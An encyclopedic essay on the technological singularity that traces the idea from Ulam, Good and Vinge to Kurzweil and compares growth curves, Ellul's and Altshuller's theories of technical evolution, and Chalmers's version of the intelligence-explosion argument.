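# The technological singularity as a turning point in the self-enhancement of technical systems

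## What is meant by a singularity, a turning point and a self-enhancing system

The technological singularity is a predicted break in human history that would follow from runaway technical progress. In the best-known version, machines become able to design better machines, those design better ones still, and technology soon changes faster than people can understand or control. Forecasters have proposed many dates for it, most in the first half of this century, and several heads of AI companies said in 2026 that it had begun or was about to begin. Critics reply that growth in technology tends to level off, or that the word has too many meanings to be useful.

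The prediction of a singularity rests on the ordinary fact that technology helps to make technology. People use better tools to make still better ones, usually without disruption. Before asking whether this process can run away, one has to know what is improving what.

### Systems that help to improve themselves

A technical system is a set of artefacts and methods that work together, whether a single machine or the whole technology of a society. Self-enhancement is a process in which a technical system's output helps improve that same system, with or without human involvement. When AI systems help build more capable successors, the process is usually called recursive self-improvement. It may speed up, continue at a steady rate or gradually stop.

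A compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a processor, is an example of self-enhancement on a single machine. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so that it can process its own code. If they add a method for producing faster programs, they can run the compiler on itself to get a faster compiler. This works only once, because another pass over the same code yields the same program. The compiler doesn't improve again until somebody has a new idea.

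At the scale of a company and its tools, an AI developer can use its current model to write code and run experiments for the next one. This loop can repeat many times because each new model takes over the work of the last.

Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* describes a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which population and technology strengthen each other across a whole society. More people have more ideas, better technology feeds more people, and population grows until output per head is back at subsistence. Because of this feedback, population in the model grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size.

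How much outside help a system needs to enhance itself depends on the choice of boundary. Engineers are outside the compiler but part of the company, and the chips that the AI company gets from outside are part of the society's technology. The same loop can therefore depend on more and more outside help at one scale and on none at a larger one. Sandberg makes a related distinction between a local singularity, in which one entity or a small group takes off, and a global one, in which the whole economy does.

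### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, the mathematician and computer pioneer. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology kept advancing faster and seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. He did not attribute this view to either speaker, though later writers usually treat it as von Neumann's own forecast. His account of the conversation is one sentence long and includes no date, mechanism or mention of intelligent machines.

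The idea of a technological singularity is older than the term. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find it in the work of the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction to a general "Law of Acceleration". Adams later extended the law to human thought and expected the rate of progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism, arguing that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion".

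Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, connected the mechanism with the word "singularity". The entry *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces his recollection that he first spoke of a technological singularity on a panel in 1982. He published the idea in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, comparing the coming transition to the "knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". His concern was partly professional, since an author who set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to remain intelligible.

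*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) gave the idea its standard form. Vinge expected the break to come when computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, or biology produced intelligence greater than human. He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Once such intelligence drove progress, it would create still greater intelligence in even less time, leading to "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He noted that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intellect essential to the singularity. Without it, he thought, there would only be a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed.

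Vinge also described what would happen if he were wrong. Hardware performance would begin to level off early in the 2000s because nobody had managed to automate the increasingly complex design work needed to keep improving it. People would own some very powerful machines and might call the period a golden age, but progress would have ended. Only self-enhancement fails in this scenario, because the machines exist but cannot do the work of improving machines. Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a 2007 talk on the possibility that the singularity does not happen.

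The inventor Ray Kurzweil gives the word another meaning. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He explains the mathematical sense with the function y = 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero, but he does not apply that sense to technology. He writes that growth rates will remain finite and that, strictly speaking, there will be "no discontinuity, no rupture". He describes the singularity as the "nearly vertical phase" of exponential growth, which looks like a break only to people whose intelligence has not grown along with the technology. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) repeats that the term is a metaphor for our inability to comprehend the change, and still expects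 the singularity around 2045.

Vinge's singularity is an event with a definite cause, whereas Kurzweil's is a stretch of a smooth curve that is too steep for an observer to keep up with. Current usage shifts between the two. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explains this as a threshold at which AI can improve itself. In December he said on another podcast that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", which Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, defines as the turning point at which AI transcends human control and comprehension. Taken at face value, the second remark places in the future an event that the first placed in the present. The two are compatible if the first was about the start of a process and the second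 about its consequences, but Altman did not say so, and Sanders notes that there is no agreed measurable threshold.

Others have also declared that the singularity has begun without naming a threshold. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, introduced an October lecture to the International Monetary Fund's meeting by saying that "we're in the early stages of the singularity" (Clark 2026, *Import AI 477*). In *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn 2026), business leaders speak of a turning point at which AI drives change faster than people can keep up. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson did propose a test, which is whether the news of September 2026 would have looked like the start of a singularity if sent back twenty years. His answer was "yes, absolutely" (quoted in Tabarrok 2026, *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*). This is a reasonable test of whether the world has become strange by the standards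 of 2006, but it leaves open whether the process behind the strangeness is speeding itself up.

### Nine meanings and three components

Sandberg collected nine meanings of "technological singularity" from the literature. Some describe a kind of growth, some describe a level of ability, and one concerns the limits of forecasting. The right-hand column below relates each meaning to the shape of a growth curve.

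| Meaning | What it says | Feature of a growth curve |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster | The whole curve, with no special date |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds the development of more | The start of a strong loop |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter still | The start of a strong loop |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Something smarter than people comes to exist | A level that the curve passes |
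| Prediction horizon | Nobody can foresee what follows | None |
| Phase transition | New forms of organisation replace old ones | None |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection ends in a crisis | The end of one pattern of growth |
| Inflexion point | Growth turns from speeding up to slowing down | The middle of an S-curve |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress becomes infinite in finite time | A vertical asymptote |

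According to Sandberg, the last of these has few, if any, defenders. He complains that the word "singularity" has nonetheless led people to assume that every singularity involves an infinite quantity, and to dismiss the subject as unphysical.

Superintelligence can emerge without any acceleration. Sandberg illustrates this with a simple model in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence grows linearly from far below it. Observers notice little change for a long time because they are poor at distinguishing levels of ability below their own. When the machines then pass through the narrow human range, they seem to improve suddenly. The consequences for people could be enormous, so a technology can bring about a turning point for those it affects even if its own growth rate never changes.

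Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, argues for more unity than this list suggests, because every careful account of a singularity occurring by the middle of this century combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Acceleration is the growing rate of change in some quantity, such as computations per dollar or economic output. Superintelligence is a level of ability at which ordinary measures such as IQ lose their meaning. Discontinuity makes the singularity "a turning-point in human history". Eden derives it from black holes rather than from mathematics. An outside observer cannot see past a black hole's event horizon, and nothing that crosses it comes back.

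The analysis is useful mainly because a view can include some of the components without the others. Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, because the next step in cosmic evolution need be no more important than earlier ones. Ulam's sentence, the founding quotation of the tradition, describes acceleration and a break but not superintelligence, so it does not satisfy the definition. More importantly, showing acceleration is not enough to show discontinuity, which requires something further. Whether growth alone can produce a break depends on the kind of growth.

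### Four growth curves

Let A stand for the capability of some technical system, which could be the speed of a chip or the output of an economy, and let it start at A = 1. A simple equation for self-enhancement is

dA/dt = kA^p

The left-hand side is the rate, per year, at which A is growing at a given moment. The number k sets the general pace, here 0.35 a year. The growth exponent p is how strongly the capability already reached feeds back into further growth. With p = 0 there is no feedback, and A gains the same amount every year. The larger p is, the more each gain adds to the speed of the next.

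A fourth curve adds a ceiling by multiplying the speed of growth by (1 − A/1,000). This factor makes almost no difference while A is small, but brings growth to a halt as A nears 1,000. With p = 1, the result is the logistic curve, the standard example of an S-curve, which starts slowly, accelerates and then levels off. The levelling off is called saturation.

| Years | p = 0.8 | p = 1 (exponential) | p = 1.2 (hyperbolic) | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
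|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 14 | 33 | 412 | 32 |
| 14 | 30 | 134 | 312 million | 119 |
| 20 | 80 | 1,097 | no value | 523 |
| 30 | 286 | 36,316 | no value | 973 |

The value of p determines how the doubling time changes as the system grows. With p = 1, the system doubles every two years. With p = 0.8, the first doubling takes 2.1 years and each later one takes about 15 percent longer than the one before. With p = 1.2, the first doubling takes 1.85 years and each later one takes about 13 percent less time than the one before. These shrinking intervals add up to a finite total of 14.3 years, just as the sum of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on never exceeds one. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, and the date at which A becomes infinite is called a finite-time singularity.

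Growth is super-exponential when its percentage rate keeps rising, as it does with p = 1.2. Not all such growth ends in a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil, for example, believes that the growth rate of information technology itself grows exponentially. This would produce a steeper curve than any in the table's second or third column, but its value would still be finite at every date.

On the slow curve, where p = 0.8, the system enhances itself and adds more each year than the year before, with no ceiling. Yet its growth rate falls from 35% a year at the start to about 21% after ten years. Self-enhancement can therefore continue indefinitely without running away or levelling off. None of the four curves turns down, because the equations leave out any decay or damage that could cause regression, the loss of a capability that a system once had.

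### What "turning point" can mean

On such curves the phrase "turning point" can pick out three quite different places.

The onset threshold is the point at which a feedback loop becomes strong enough to speed itself up without more and more input from outside. Doublings that used to take longer and longer, unless somebody added more engineers or money, begin to come faster by themselves. None of the four curves contains such a point, because it would appear as a change in the feedback rule, and each curve follows one rule throughout. For example, a system might follow the curve with p = 0.8 for ten years, until p jumps to 1.2 because machines have taken over work that people used to do. The threshold would lie at year 10, when A is only 14, and the finite-time singularity at year 18.4. Someone who places the singularity at the threshold and someone who places it at the asymptote would therefore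 date it more than eight years apart on the same curve.

A finite-time singularity is an odd sort of turning point because nothing in the world can reach it. Sandberg points out that a model can still fit present and near-future growth well, even if it stops applying before the critical date, when factors it omits take over. He cites the view of the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette that such singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". On this reading, the present pattern of growth must end by the critical date at the latest. The equation doesn't predict what will replace it, which might be a new kind of growth, a plateau or a collapse.

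The inflection point ends the acceleration phase, in which each year adds more than the last. After it, each year adds less. On the logistic curve above, it comes after 19.7 years, when A reaches 500, half the ceiling. It is nearly the opposite of an onset, but it may be the most dramatic time to live through, because growth per year is greatest then and the system climbs from a tenth of its ceiling to nine tenths in about twelve and a half years. Sandberg suggests that if the useful facts about nature are finite, the singularity would probably be this inflection point, a historically brief passage from a pre-technological state to a fully developed one.

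"Acceleration" can mean rising yearly gains or a rising percentage rate of growth. In the acceleration phase of a logistic curve, the yearly gains rise, but the percentage rate falls from the start and has halved by the inflection point. In a system past its onset threshold, the percentage rate rises. Evidence of rising yearly gains is therefore compatible with a runaway loop, steady exponential growth, the slow curve and the first half of an S-curve. After ten years, the exponential and logistic curves stand at 33 and 32, a difference that hardly any real measurement of technology could detect.

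An ordinary exponential curve has none of these turning points. Kurzweil writes of a "knee of the curve", the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, but the knee's position depends on where the graph ends. If one draws the exponential from the table up to year 10, it reaches a tenth of its final height at year 3.4. If one draws it up to year 20, it does so at year 13.4. Kurzweil's forecast could still be right, since an exponential trend could well outpace human understanding at some date. But that date would depend on human understanding as much as on technology, so it could not be determined from data on the trend alone.

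The turning point one finds also depends on the scale of the system. A single technology can be well past its inflection point while the technology of the society around it is still accelerating. Fisher and Severini describe how Kurzweil relies on this, with each technology following its own S-curve and the succession of technologies adding up to continued exponential growth. Whether technologies succeed one another in that way depends on how technical systems evolve and cannot be determined from the equations above.

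## Theories of how technical systems evolve

Theories of technical evolution disagree about growth partly because they apply to systems of different sizes. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul wrote about the technology of whole societies and argued that its growth causes further growth. The Soviet engineer Genrich Altshuller studied patents for particular products and concluded that each product's improvement eventually levels off. Kurzweil holds a version of both views, arguing that individual technologies level off but progress across successive technologies keeps accelerating.

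### Ellul's self-augmenting technique

Ellul published *La technique* in 1954, and an English translation, *The Technological Society*, followed in 1964. Elwell (2026) explains in *Technique and Control* that "technique" is broader than "technology" and covers every standardised, rational procedure for reaching a goal, including machines, bureaucracies and goal-directed habits of thought. Technique is a technical system that spans a whole society, which is wider than what most writers on the singularity have in mind.

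Ellul described self-augmentation as one of the characteristics of modern technique and put it into two laws: technical progress within a given civilisation is irreversible, and it tends to advance by geometric rather than arithmetic progression.

Jacques Ellul gave two reasons for the growth of techniques. The first is that new techniques create problems that only further techniques can solve. Heystee (2023) recounts one of Ellul's examples in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*. More productive machines required new commercial methods, and making and buying more goods drew people into cities. Cities then needed planning, as well as mass amusement to make life in them tolerable. The second reason is that a discovery in one field has uses in several others, and the more techniques there are, the more ways people can combine them.

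Ellul wrote that human intervention in this succession "appears only as an incidental cause". He often described technique as if it were an agent, but Heystee warns against taking this literally, since technique exists only in what people and machines do.

The law of geometric growth describes ordinary exponential growth, in which the percentage rate is constant. The argument from combination would support a stronger conclusion than the one Ellul drew. Ten techniques form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. If a fixed share of the pairs yielded something new each year, doubling the number of techniques would roughly quadruple the number of inventions per year, and the percentage rate would rise. Whether this happens in practice depends on how many of the possible pairs people can try, which is the central question for mathematical models of invention by combination.

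Ellul's argument that technical solutions create new problems does not determine how fast technology develops. If each solution creates one new problem, the work continues forever at the same pace. For the pace to increase, each solution must create more than one problem, and people must manage to solve them. The need for a technical solution does not guarantee that one exists, and Ellul's mechanism does not explain why solutions should keep up with problems. He accepted that particular fields stall from time to time, but he regarded these stalls as exceptions to a general acceleration.

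Heystee applies the mechanism to AI, arguing that image recognition and language software arose because people had to process the growing quantities of data that earlier techniques had produced, not from idle curiosity or financial incentives. This is hard to accept as it stands, because the need to process data is what made the software worth paying for, so the two explanations are compatible. Moreover, nearly every invention answers some earlier technical difficulty, so the fact that AI does too does not show that the difficulty alone was decisive.

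### Whether anyone can stop it

Ellul also held that technique is autonomous. Autonomy concerns what governs technique, whereas self-augmentation concerns how it grows. *The Technological System* accordingly places autonomy among the characteristics of the technological phenomenon and self-augmentation among those of technological progress. Autonomy means in practice that economic and political conditions do not determine technical progress, and in moral terms that efficiency has become the only standard by which people judge a technique. *Confronting the Technological Society* (Matlack, 2014) sums up the result as a technical complex that has outgrown human control as a whole, even if people can govern individual technologies.

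The philosopher David Roden criticizes this position in *In and Out of Control*. He finds in Ellul both a theory that technique is essentially the pursuit of efficiency and a theory of the conditions under which it becomes autonomous. He argues that the two are incompatible, because a technique can become autonomous only if people can replicate it across different contexts of use, which does not fit the idea of a fixed essence. Roden therefore drops the idea of an essence and bases the theory on replication. In his version, technical processes may still be self-augmenting and uncontrollable, much as Ellul described them, but there are no grounds for claiming that they prescribe a particular set of values.

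Roden does not conclude that people control technique, but if technique has no essence, its being out of control cannot follow from its nature. Anyone who claims that nobody can stop it presumably has to argue from facts about how particular techniques spread, which differ from case to case. If anyone with a laptop can copy a method, no single company or government can end its use by giving it up. But firms could end the use of a method that needs a factory only a few of them can build, and so could a state that regulates them. Self-augmentation does not determine whether a technique can be stopped. An AI developer that uses its current model to build the next one has a self-enhancing loop, but its directors could still shut the loop down.

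Technical systems still need people. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) calls biological humans "obligatory" components of present-day systems such as cities and financial markets, which depend on people much as an animal depends on its vital organs. This suggests that people acting together could halt any of these systems. But Roden adds that people also depend on technical and cultural infrastructure, even for abilities as basic as arithmetic with large numbers. People could halt these systems only by giving up much of what the systems enable them to do.

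Vaccari (2020) raises a different objection in *Neosubstantivism as Cosmotechnics*, which identifies the singularity with Ellul's self-augmentation carried to infinity. He argues that believers in the singularity present acceleration as spontaneous and free of vested interests, when a few powerful people actually manage it. He also thinks the belief is becoming a self-fulfilling prophecy, because it keeps investment going when markets fall.

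Kurzweil does not predict infinite progress, but Vaccari's point about investment still holds. If technology accelerates only because investors put in more money every year, the loop has not yet crossed the onset threshold. Defining the system broadly enough to include the investors would make their beliefs and decisions part of the mechanism, and Ellul could then no longer call human intervention incidental.

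### The S-curve in TRIZ

Altshuller's theory of inventive problem solving, known as TRIZ after its Russian initials, describes how individual products develop, which Ellul's theory does little to explain. TRIZ practitioners believe that all engineering systems follow a set of trends, which they arrange in a hierarchy with the S-curve at the top.

*S-curve*, a reference page of the International TRIZ Association (MATRIZ), describes how a "main parameter of value" changes over the life of a system. This parameter is a property that decides whether people buy the product. For the fax machine, it was transmission speed. One product can have several such parameters, each with its own S-curve.

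A new system exists only as an idea, a sketch or a prototype. It has many faults and earns nothing, and its main parameter hardly changes. If the system survives, it enters a transition in which it is nearly ready for the market or already serves a small niche, and the parameter starts to rise noticeably. This stage is also risky, because the product has to compete with both other new systems and mature ones, and buyers may well reject it.

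Rapid growth begins when manufacturers mass-produce the system. They adapt it to new uses, and its surroundings begin to adapt to it. At maturity, the system reaches one or more limits of its development. It is still in mass production, but small improvements require disproportionate resources, so the parameter rises slowly or not at all. In decline, the parameter falls. The system may become a toy, a decoration or sports equipment, or it may remain in use in a specialised field or as part of a larger system.

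The inflection point of a logistic curve would fall within the stage of rapid growth, but the description of that stage does not identify it. An analyst could therefore correctly place a product in this stage without knowing whether its growth was still accelerating. The logistic curve has no counterpart to the stage of decline.

Altshuller recommended four indicators for finding a system's position: the behaviour of the parameter, the number of patents, how inventive those patents are, and profitability. The number of patents should peak twice, first when mass production begins and again when firms try to prolong the life of a mature product. He graded inventiveness from simple adjustments up to new scientific principles, such as those behind the laser. It should start high and mostly fall.

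Reliable indicators of this kind would be very useful because they could show an approaching ceiling before the growth data did. But MATRIZ concedes that the indicators have serious practical limitations and that analyses based on them "were not always reliable". Grading an invention is partly subjective, and the profit from a component of a larger product can be almost impossible to work out.

The theory also has logical problems. According to MATRIZ's *Trend of S-curve evolution*, a system moves along its curve only if its value keeps increasing, and every other trend is a way of increasing value. Any improvement then counts as movement along the S-curve, even improvement that continues forever. It is hard to see what observation would refute this claim. It is also unclear how value can keep increasing through a last stage in which the parameter declines.

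The evidence for the theory is weaker than its confident claims suggest. Altshuller derived his trends from a large number of patents, but Lin and Yatsunenko (2025) report in *Patent analysis methodology for validating and developing the Trends of Engineering Systems* that no formal version of his procedures has survived, so nobody can simply repeat his analysis. They call their own study, written for a TRIZ specialist's degree, "a first step" towards an empirical test. They eventually want to test the hypothesis that different trends are active at different stages of the S-curve.

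Their method starts with a written history of a product, which they divide into stages using 30 characteristics. For each stage, they compile the vocabulary that inventors used at the time, then search for patents in several rounds, improving the vocabulary as they go. They tested the method in detail on the fax machine, from 1843 to the present. The search produced a sample of 850 highly relevant patents, and 85% of its results were relevant, compared with 45% for a conventional search.

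This is a good result for a search method, but it does not test the S-curve. Lin and Yatsunenko chose the fax machine because it had already gone through all the stages. They also assigned the stages before collecting the patents, partly by expert judgement, so the patents cannot independently confirm that the stages exist. They estimate that regular patterns would appear only after someone had applied the method to 30 to 50 systems. At the 20 to 40 hours they allow for each system, that would take 600 to 2,000 hours, or at most about a year's work for one person, so a proper test is quite feasible. It would still leave a gap for AI, because the method does not extend to software patents.

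The study's most interesting material is about decline. Manufacturers began to electrify meat grinders in the 1920s. From 1996 on, 83.7% of the relevant patents in the United States and Europe were for attachments to other kitchen machines, while inventors in China patented hand-cranked grinders in 2015, 2017 and 2022. Lin and Yatsunenko call this return to simpler designs "technological regression" and explain it as an adaptation to markets with less money and less reliable electricity.

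Factories can still make electric grinders, so this is not regression in the sense of a lost capability. Pagers come closer to that, since Japan closed its last paging service in 2019, long after phones had replaced pagers. Society lost very little when the system disappeared, so the case does not count against Ellul's law of irreversibility, which he stated for a civilisation rather than a single device.

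### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

If individual technologies level off, technology as a whole can keep growing only if new ones replace them. This replacement is the core of Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) presents technology as a continuation of biological evolution, with two feedback loops. First, people use the more capable methods from one stage to create the next, which makes progress exponential. Second, as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows. Each approach, or paradigm, delivers exponential growth until its potential is exhausted, and then a new one takes over.

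The tool-making loop is easiest to see in the design of computers. Engineers designed the first ones with pencil and paper and built them with screwdrivers and wire. Kurzweil writes that fifty years later, a designer set some high-level parameters and a computer worked out twelve levels of intermediate design.

Computing is also his main evidence for the chain. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 machines from across the twentieth century and found five successive paradigms: mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 (26% annual growth), every two years between 1950 and 1966 (41%), and every year by the time he wrote (100%).

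These shrinking doubling times matter more than Kurzweil's better-known statement that the rate of progress doubles every decade, because that statement also fits ordinary exponential growth. If a quantity grows by about 7% a year, both the quantity and its annual gain double in ten years. The doubling times in computing suggest faster growth, in which the percentage rate itself rises. Kurzweil's longer list of milestones, from the first cells to the Web, raises separate measurement problems.

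In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) drew a similar picture, with improvements in hardware lying on top of the curves of individual technologies, and introduced his forecast with the words "If this goes on". For this trend to continue, a better technology must be physically possible, and somebody must find it. It must also get through the risky transition from laboratory to market by the time the old one slows down, or there will be a plateau between them. And it must improve the same parameter. Kurzweil tracks speed per dollar because it reflects innovation of every kind, whereas a curve of transistor size would end once transistors could shrink no further.

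Even an unbroken chain of S-curves need not produce accelerating growth. Suppose that every new technology raises the ceiling tenfold and that the first takes ten years to do so. If each successor also takes ten years, growth averages 26% a year indefinitely. If each takes 20% longer than the one before, average growth falls to 21% a year during the second technology and 17% during the third, and keeps falling, although no ceiling is final. If each takes 20% less time, the intervals of 10, 8, 6.4 years and so on add up to only 50 years, and the chain has a finite-time singularity. The outcome depends on the spacing of the curves, which their individual shapes do not determine.

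Kurzweil's feedback loops are meant to explain why the intervals between successive technologies should shrink. Better tools do speed up the search for a successor, but they do not ensure that one exists. If each successor is much harder to find than the last, the faster search may only keep the intervals from growing. The loop in which successful technologies attract more resources has a limit at the scale of a whole society, because spending on a technology can outgrow the economy only until it takes up most of it.

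The remaining argument is an induction from past cases. Computing has had five paradigms, with four transitions between them, which is encouraging but hardly enough to establish a law. Kurzweil expected the shrinking of transistors to end by 2019 and another paradigm to follow. Integrated circuits still do nearly all of the world's computing, so the next transition, which would test his prediction, has not happened yet.

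### Acceleration phase and intelligence explosion

The acceleration phase of an S-curve and an intelligence explosion both look like growth that is speeding up. In this phase of the logistic curve, the yearly gains rise, but the percentage growth rate, k(1 − A/K) with K as the ceiling, falls from the start. The table below shows this for the values used earlier, k = 0.35 and K = 1,000. Its last column gives the percentage rate on the hyperbolic curve with p = 1.2, which has no ceiling.

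| A | Logistic: gain per year | Logistic: percentage rate | Logistic: change in that rate when A rises by 1% | Hyperbolic: percentage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 35% | −0.001% | 35% |
| 100 | 31.5 | 31.5% | −0.11% | 88% |
| 250 | 65.6 | 26% | −0.33% | 106% |
| 500 | 87.5 | 17.5% | −1% | 121% |
| 750 | 65.6 | 9% | −3% | 132% |

The fourth column shows what economists call an elasticity, here the percentage change in the growth rate when A rises by 1%. The yearly gain is A multiplied by the percentage growth rate, so it keeps increasing as long as that rate falls by less than 1% for each 1% rise in A. On the logistic curve, this holds up to the inflection point at A = 500. An explosion requires the percentage growth rate to rise as A rises. When the elasticity is between −1 and 0, growth accelerates in absolute terms without exploding. The whole acceleration phase of a logistic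 curve lies in this range.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the same elasticity to define a software intelligence explosion. The explosion occurs if, with the model's other inputs held constant, the elasticity stays above some positive number as A grows without limit. This definition excludes a temporary rise in the growth rate and a growth rate that settles at a constant value.

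The strict definition of an explosion also excludes Kurzweil's law, at least if one takes his "double" exponential literally. On such a curve, growth stays super-exponential forever because the percentage rate keeps rising, but the elasticity of that rate with respect to A falls towards zero. Kurzweil's growth would still count as an explosion under the looser definition, which requires only that the growth rate rise over a long range.

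The looser definition is probably better for real systems, since any system with a ceiling must fail the strict test. If the hyperbolic curve is given the same ceiling of 1,000, its percentage rate rises until A reaches about 167 and then declines, while its yearly gain keeps increasing until about 545. The explosion therefore occupies only the early part of the acceleration phase and ends long before the inflection point. The acceleration phase of an S-curve may contain an explosion, but it is not in itself the start of one.

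Early data may be unable to tell these cases apart, since an exponential and a logistic curve start out almost identical. METR, an organisation that measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, described growth since 2019 as exponential and found that S-curves fitted to its data put the inflection point far in the future. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to the same data and found an inflection point that had already passed. The paper presents this as evidence that exponential forecasts are fragile, not as a forecast of its own. The fit dates from February 2026, so it does not show where AI stands at the end of that year.

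Another proposal divides AI capability into a model's base abilities and its ability to reason, each improving at its own rate. It implies an inflection point in the near future. This is in effect Kurzweil's succession of technologies limited to two, and the conclusion presumably depends on no third source of improvement appearing before then.

A strong explosion should be easier to detect than a distant ceiling. On the hyperbolic curve, the percentage rate has already more than doubled when A reaches 100. But a rising rate can have outside causes. If a company doubles its research budget every year, its technology may improve faster for a while even though the technology contributes nothing to its own improvement. The definition in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* therefore holds other inputs constant, although no real AI company does this.

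The choice of A also matters, because the same period of AI development could look steady on one measure and accelerating on another. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers what happens if effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, continues to grow exponentially. Capabilities would grow only linearly if each new one required a constant multiple of the compute behind the last, but exponentially if they grew in proportion to compute. Recursive self-improvement could in principle make growth super-exponential, but the automation of AI research has only just begun, and it is unknown at what point frictions will start to slow it.

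## The argument that self-improving machines must cause an intelligence explosion

Measurements of AI progress cannot yet show whether recursive self-improvement will become explosive. An older argument concludes that it must, simply because designing machines takes intelligence. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, concluded that an "ultraintelligent" machine would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. With the steps he left unstated, the argument runs as follows:

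1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it can design a machine better than itself.
5. Each later machine can likewise design one better than itself.
6. Every machine does what it is capable of doing.
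7. So there will be a series of ever better machines, and they will leave human intelligence far behind.

Steps 4 to 6 come from the philosopher David Chalmers, who reconstructed the argument in *The Singularity* (2010).

The word "unquestionably" fits step 3 best, because that step almost follows from the definition. Even so, a better designer may only reach the same design sooner or more cheaply. If people could already design the best possible machine, step 4 would be false.

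Step 5 needs much more support. Good gave no reason why each machine's advantage over its maker should recur in the next generation, and the advantage could shrink. For example, the first machine might be 10% more intelligent than its makers, the second 5% more intelligent than the first, the third 2.5% more intelligent than the second, and so on. Each machine would be more intelligent than the last, but none would be more than about 21% more intelligent than the original human makers. Step 6 is a claim about motives and resources, which intelligence alone does not determine. The argument also includes no timescale, and the series would be an explosion only if it were fast, taking days, for example, rather than millennia.

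### Chalmers's version

Chalmers divides the argument into three premises: AI as intelligent as people will exist within centuries, AI more intelligent than any person will follow within decades, and superintelligence will follow within further decades. By superintelligence he means AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", meaning if nothing stops intelligent systems from using their abilities.

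The second of these, the extension premise, depends on people making the first human-level AI with an extendible method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but people cannot have more intelligent children by getting better at conceiving them. Simulating a brain neuron by neuron is not clearly extendible either, because beyond a certain point, a more accurate simulation is closer to the original brain but no more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Today's leading systems use machine learning, so this premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

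The third premise, on which superintelligence depends, rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. To make this exact, let G(x) be the intelligence of a system x, and G′(x) the intelligence of the best system that x is able to create. Then, whenever a is more intelligent than b,

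G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b)

Suppose people have an intelligence of 1 and can create a machine with an intelligence of 1.1. That machine is 10% more intelligent than people, so the best machine it can create is at least 10% better than the best that people can create, which gives at least 1.21. By the same reasoning, the third machine reaches at least 1.331, and the 49th passes 100.

The conclusion is very sensitive to the thesis. The table shows what happens if a 10% gain in intelligence brings slightly less or slightly more than a 10% gain in design ability.

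| Gain in design ability from a 10% gain in intelligence | 10th machine | 20th machine | 50th machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 9% (G′ = 1.1 × G^0.9) | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 10% (G′ = 1.1 × G) | 2.6 | 6.7 | 117 |
| About 11% (G′ = 1.1 × G^1.1) | 4.6 | 235 | a 49-digit number |

In the first row the series never passes 2.6. In the growth equation used earlier, by contrast, p = 0.8 slowed growth without stopping it. G′ is a fixed limit on what a designer can create, however long it works, whereas real researchers build on their predecessors' findings. Machines near 2.6 would presumably find a better design if they kept doing research. If the proportionality thesis fails, then, progress may well continue, but Chalmers loses his reason for expecting superintelligence soon.

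Even if the thesis is true, it does not by itself make the growth rate rise. If each machine takes two years to design and is 10% better than the last, capability grows exponentially at a constant rate, and 49 machines take 98 years. For an explosion, either the gains must be more than proportional or the generation time must shrink. Chalmers calls the second possibility a "speed explosion" and treats it separately. In it, each generation of designers works twice as fast as the one before, so intervals of two years, one year, six months and so on add up to only four years. Designers would have to finish the 49th machine in less than a millionth of a second, and Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics prevent the speedup from continuing indefinitely.

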